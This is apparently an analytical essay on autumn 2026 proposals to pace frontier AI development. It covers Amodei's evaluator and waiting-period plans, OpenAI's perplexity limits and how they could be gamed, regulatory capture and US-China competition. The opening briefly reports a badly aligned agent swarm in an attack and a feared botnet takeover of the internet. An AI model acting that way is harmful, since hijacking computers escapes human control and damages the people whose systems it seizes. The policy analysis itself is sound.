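Several proposals in autumn 2026 were meant to slow development without requiring anyone to identify the step at which it becomes dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind since the summer for two reasons. AI was helping to build its own successors, which had drastically sped up progress, and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, equally badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

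His reasons combined a capability trend with an incident. He also responded to those who had wanted a pause in 2023, arguing that models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, he argued, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could now greatly reduce the risk.

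The September essay set out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Evaluator access comes first because nobody could verify the other steps without it. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors work alongside a bank's own staff.

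In the earlier example, evaluators could raise *p* by giving each company better evidence of what its rival is doing. They can do this only if they have enough access and are allowed to share what they find, but OpenAI's first assessors have restricted access. Zvi attributes such limits partly to companies wanting to protect their intellectual property.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier in general. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the last principle would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Amodei still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable.

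Employees had already called for pacing in an open letter, which asked for a slower pace, not a halt. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* discusses the letter and quotes Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket engine. By November some employees wanted more than pacing. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that some insiders thought new training should stop. Senator Brian Schatz responded that it was "absolutely indefensible" to leave action until the next year. So testimony can attract political attention without a new accident, though in this case it had so far led to statements but no law.

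### A waiting period between generations

Anthropic's most specific measure is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, and he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

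Suppose the next generation of models takes 180 days to develop, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Five generations would take 180, 90, 45, 22.5 and 11.25 days, or about 349 in total. If little useful research happens during each wait, the rule would extend the total to 419 days with a 14-day wait per generation, or 799 days with a 90-day wait. More importantly, no generation could take less time than the waiting period, however fast the research became.

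A short wait therefore has little effect while development is slow and a larger effect once it speeds up. The rule doesn't require anyone to decide which generation is the dangerous one, but it limits only how often generations arrive, and each could still bring a larger gain than the last. Researchers could also keep using the previous model during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter than in the example.

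Small updates could add up without triggering a 14-day wait if Anthropic decided that none of them "advances the frontier", a problem shared by the triggers for a full assessment. Under a strict reading of that phrase, every update that set a new record would start another 14-day wait, which would give the company an incentive to combine several updates into one.

### A limit on how well a model predicts text

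Altman and Brockman propose limits that change over time on how far AI may surpass people in intelligence. The limits would apply even to perfectly aligned AI, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The safeguards for the first threshold would concern how well people can monitor a model.

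Their preferred measure, alongside other evaluations, is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in unseen text. Lower scores are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits of this kind on 22 November. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the logarithm of perplexity as 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw powerful new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and Pachocki expects more between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of 37 per cent at 0.99, 40 per cent at 0.91 and 50 per cent at 0.70.

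Such a limit would apply before anyone knew which skills a model would gain, unlike a rule triggered by a particular dangerous skill. Every small improvement in pretraining would also count towards the same fixed threshold.

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces four weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki himself lists. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It leaves out gains made after pretraining, especially from reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and tiny improvements near it could bring large gains in ability.

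*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains one reason for the first weakness. Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does. If a model's total error on a word is 1.2, its average error per token is 1.2 when the word is one token but 0.6 when it is two. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to a fixed limit than they are. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would remove this problem, though differences in the data would remain.

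The omission of later gains is more serious. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's curve, although they are almost three years apart. In the last 15 months of that period alone, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose by more than 18 points. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed most of that progress. Such a limit would restrict more today, because OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly, starting with GPT-5.3.

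Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which a complete set of rules would have to make up for. Within two weeks of each other, two rivals had published sensitive data they normally keep secret, even though they had not agreed on a limit.

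In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a simple limit on perplexity would be worthwhile but easy to game. For example, a capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also think that existing base models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

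Larsen and colleagues also warn of an overhang. Companies would keep discovering better methods that they could not use under the limit, so capability could jump if the limit were lifted or broken. The limit would then have caused the sudden change that iterative deployment is meant to avoid. Larsen and colleagues still favour it, because the time gained may outweigh the harm from a later jump, and governments could relax the limit gradually. They would also prefer to restrict research into better pretraining methods.

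### Who would decide, and who would be bound

Many critics object that the leading companies would write the rules for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's report that only rich laboratories can afford the lawyers, and that they would use the rules to keep others out. He also thinks Amodei neglects the danger of giving officials so much power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but does not want the head of the leading company to have so much say in it. Scientific American notes that Anthropic's earlier call for a pause came days after the company confidentially filed to go public.

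How much a rule protects incumbents depends on its design. Audits and embedded evaluators have fixed costs that would be harder for a small company to bear. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier instead slows the leader and lets the others catch up. A threshold that no company may cross would also help followers at first, but could later stop them from overtaking the leader.

Outsiders also can't easily check voluntary restraint. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see when it begins. The company decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. But the post notes that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. So the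 delay was probably real, though its exact length is uncertain.

A law to slow AI development would need to define what it restricts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the computation that companies spend on improving AI. They look for a definition that would slow progress substantially, still work if companies relabel their activities, and be simple enough for experts to agree on. Counting everything a company does would meet all three conditions, but would also restrict safety research and service to customers. So they exempt some activities, ignore those that use little computation, and in doubtful cases would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Some cases would still be disputed, but speed limits and tax laws also work with imperfect definitions. Enforcing the definition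 inside companies would be harder than writing it, because they have a strong incentive to describe their research as safety work.

The remaining objection is that rivals would carry on. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's first essay but expected only the release of new capabilities to slow, not research. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A federal law could bind both companies, but Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's Global Times calling the proposal an attempt to preserve American hegemony.

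Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed every American model generation by the full 90 days, and Chinese developers kept their pace, that lead would be gone after two to four generations. The lead would shrink more slowly if American research continued during the wait, or if Chinese progress depended partly on learning from American models. Amodei wants to protect the lead with export controls on chips while the two governments talk, but those controls give the Chinese government a reason to doubt that the slowdown is about safety.
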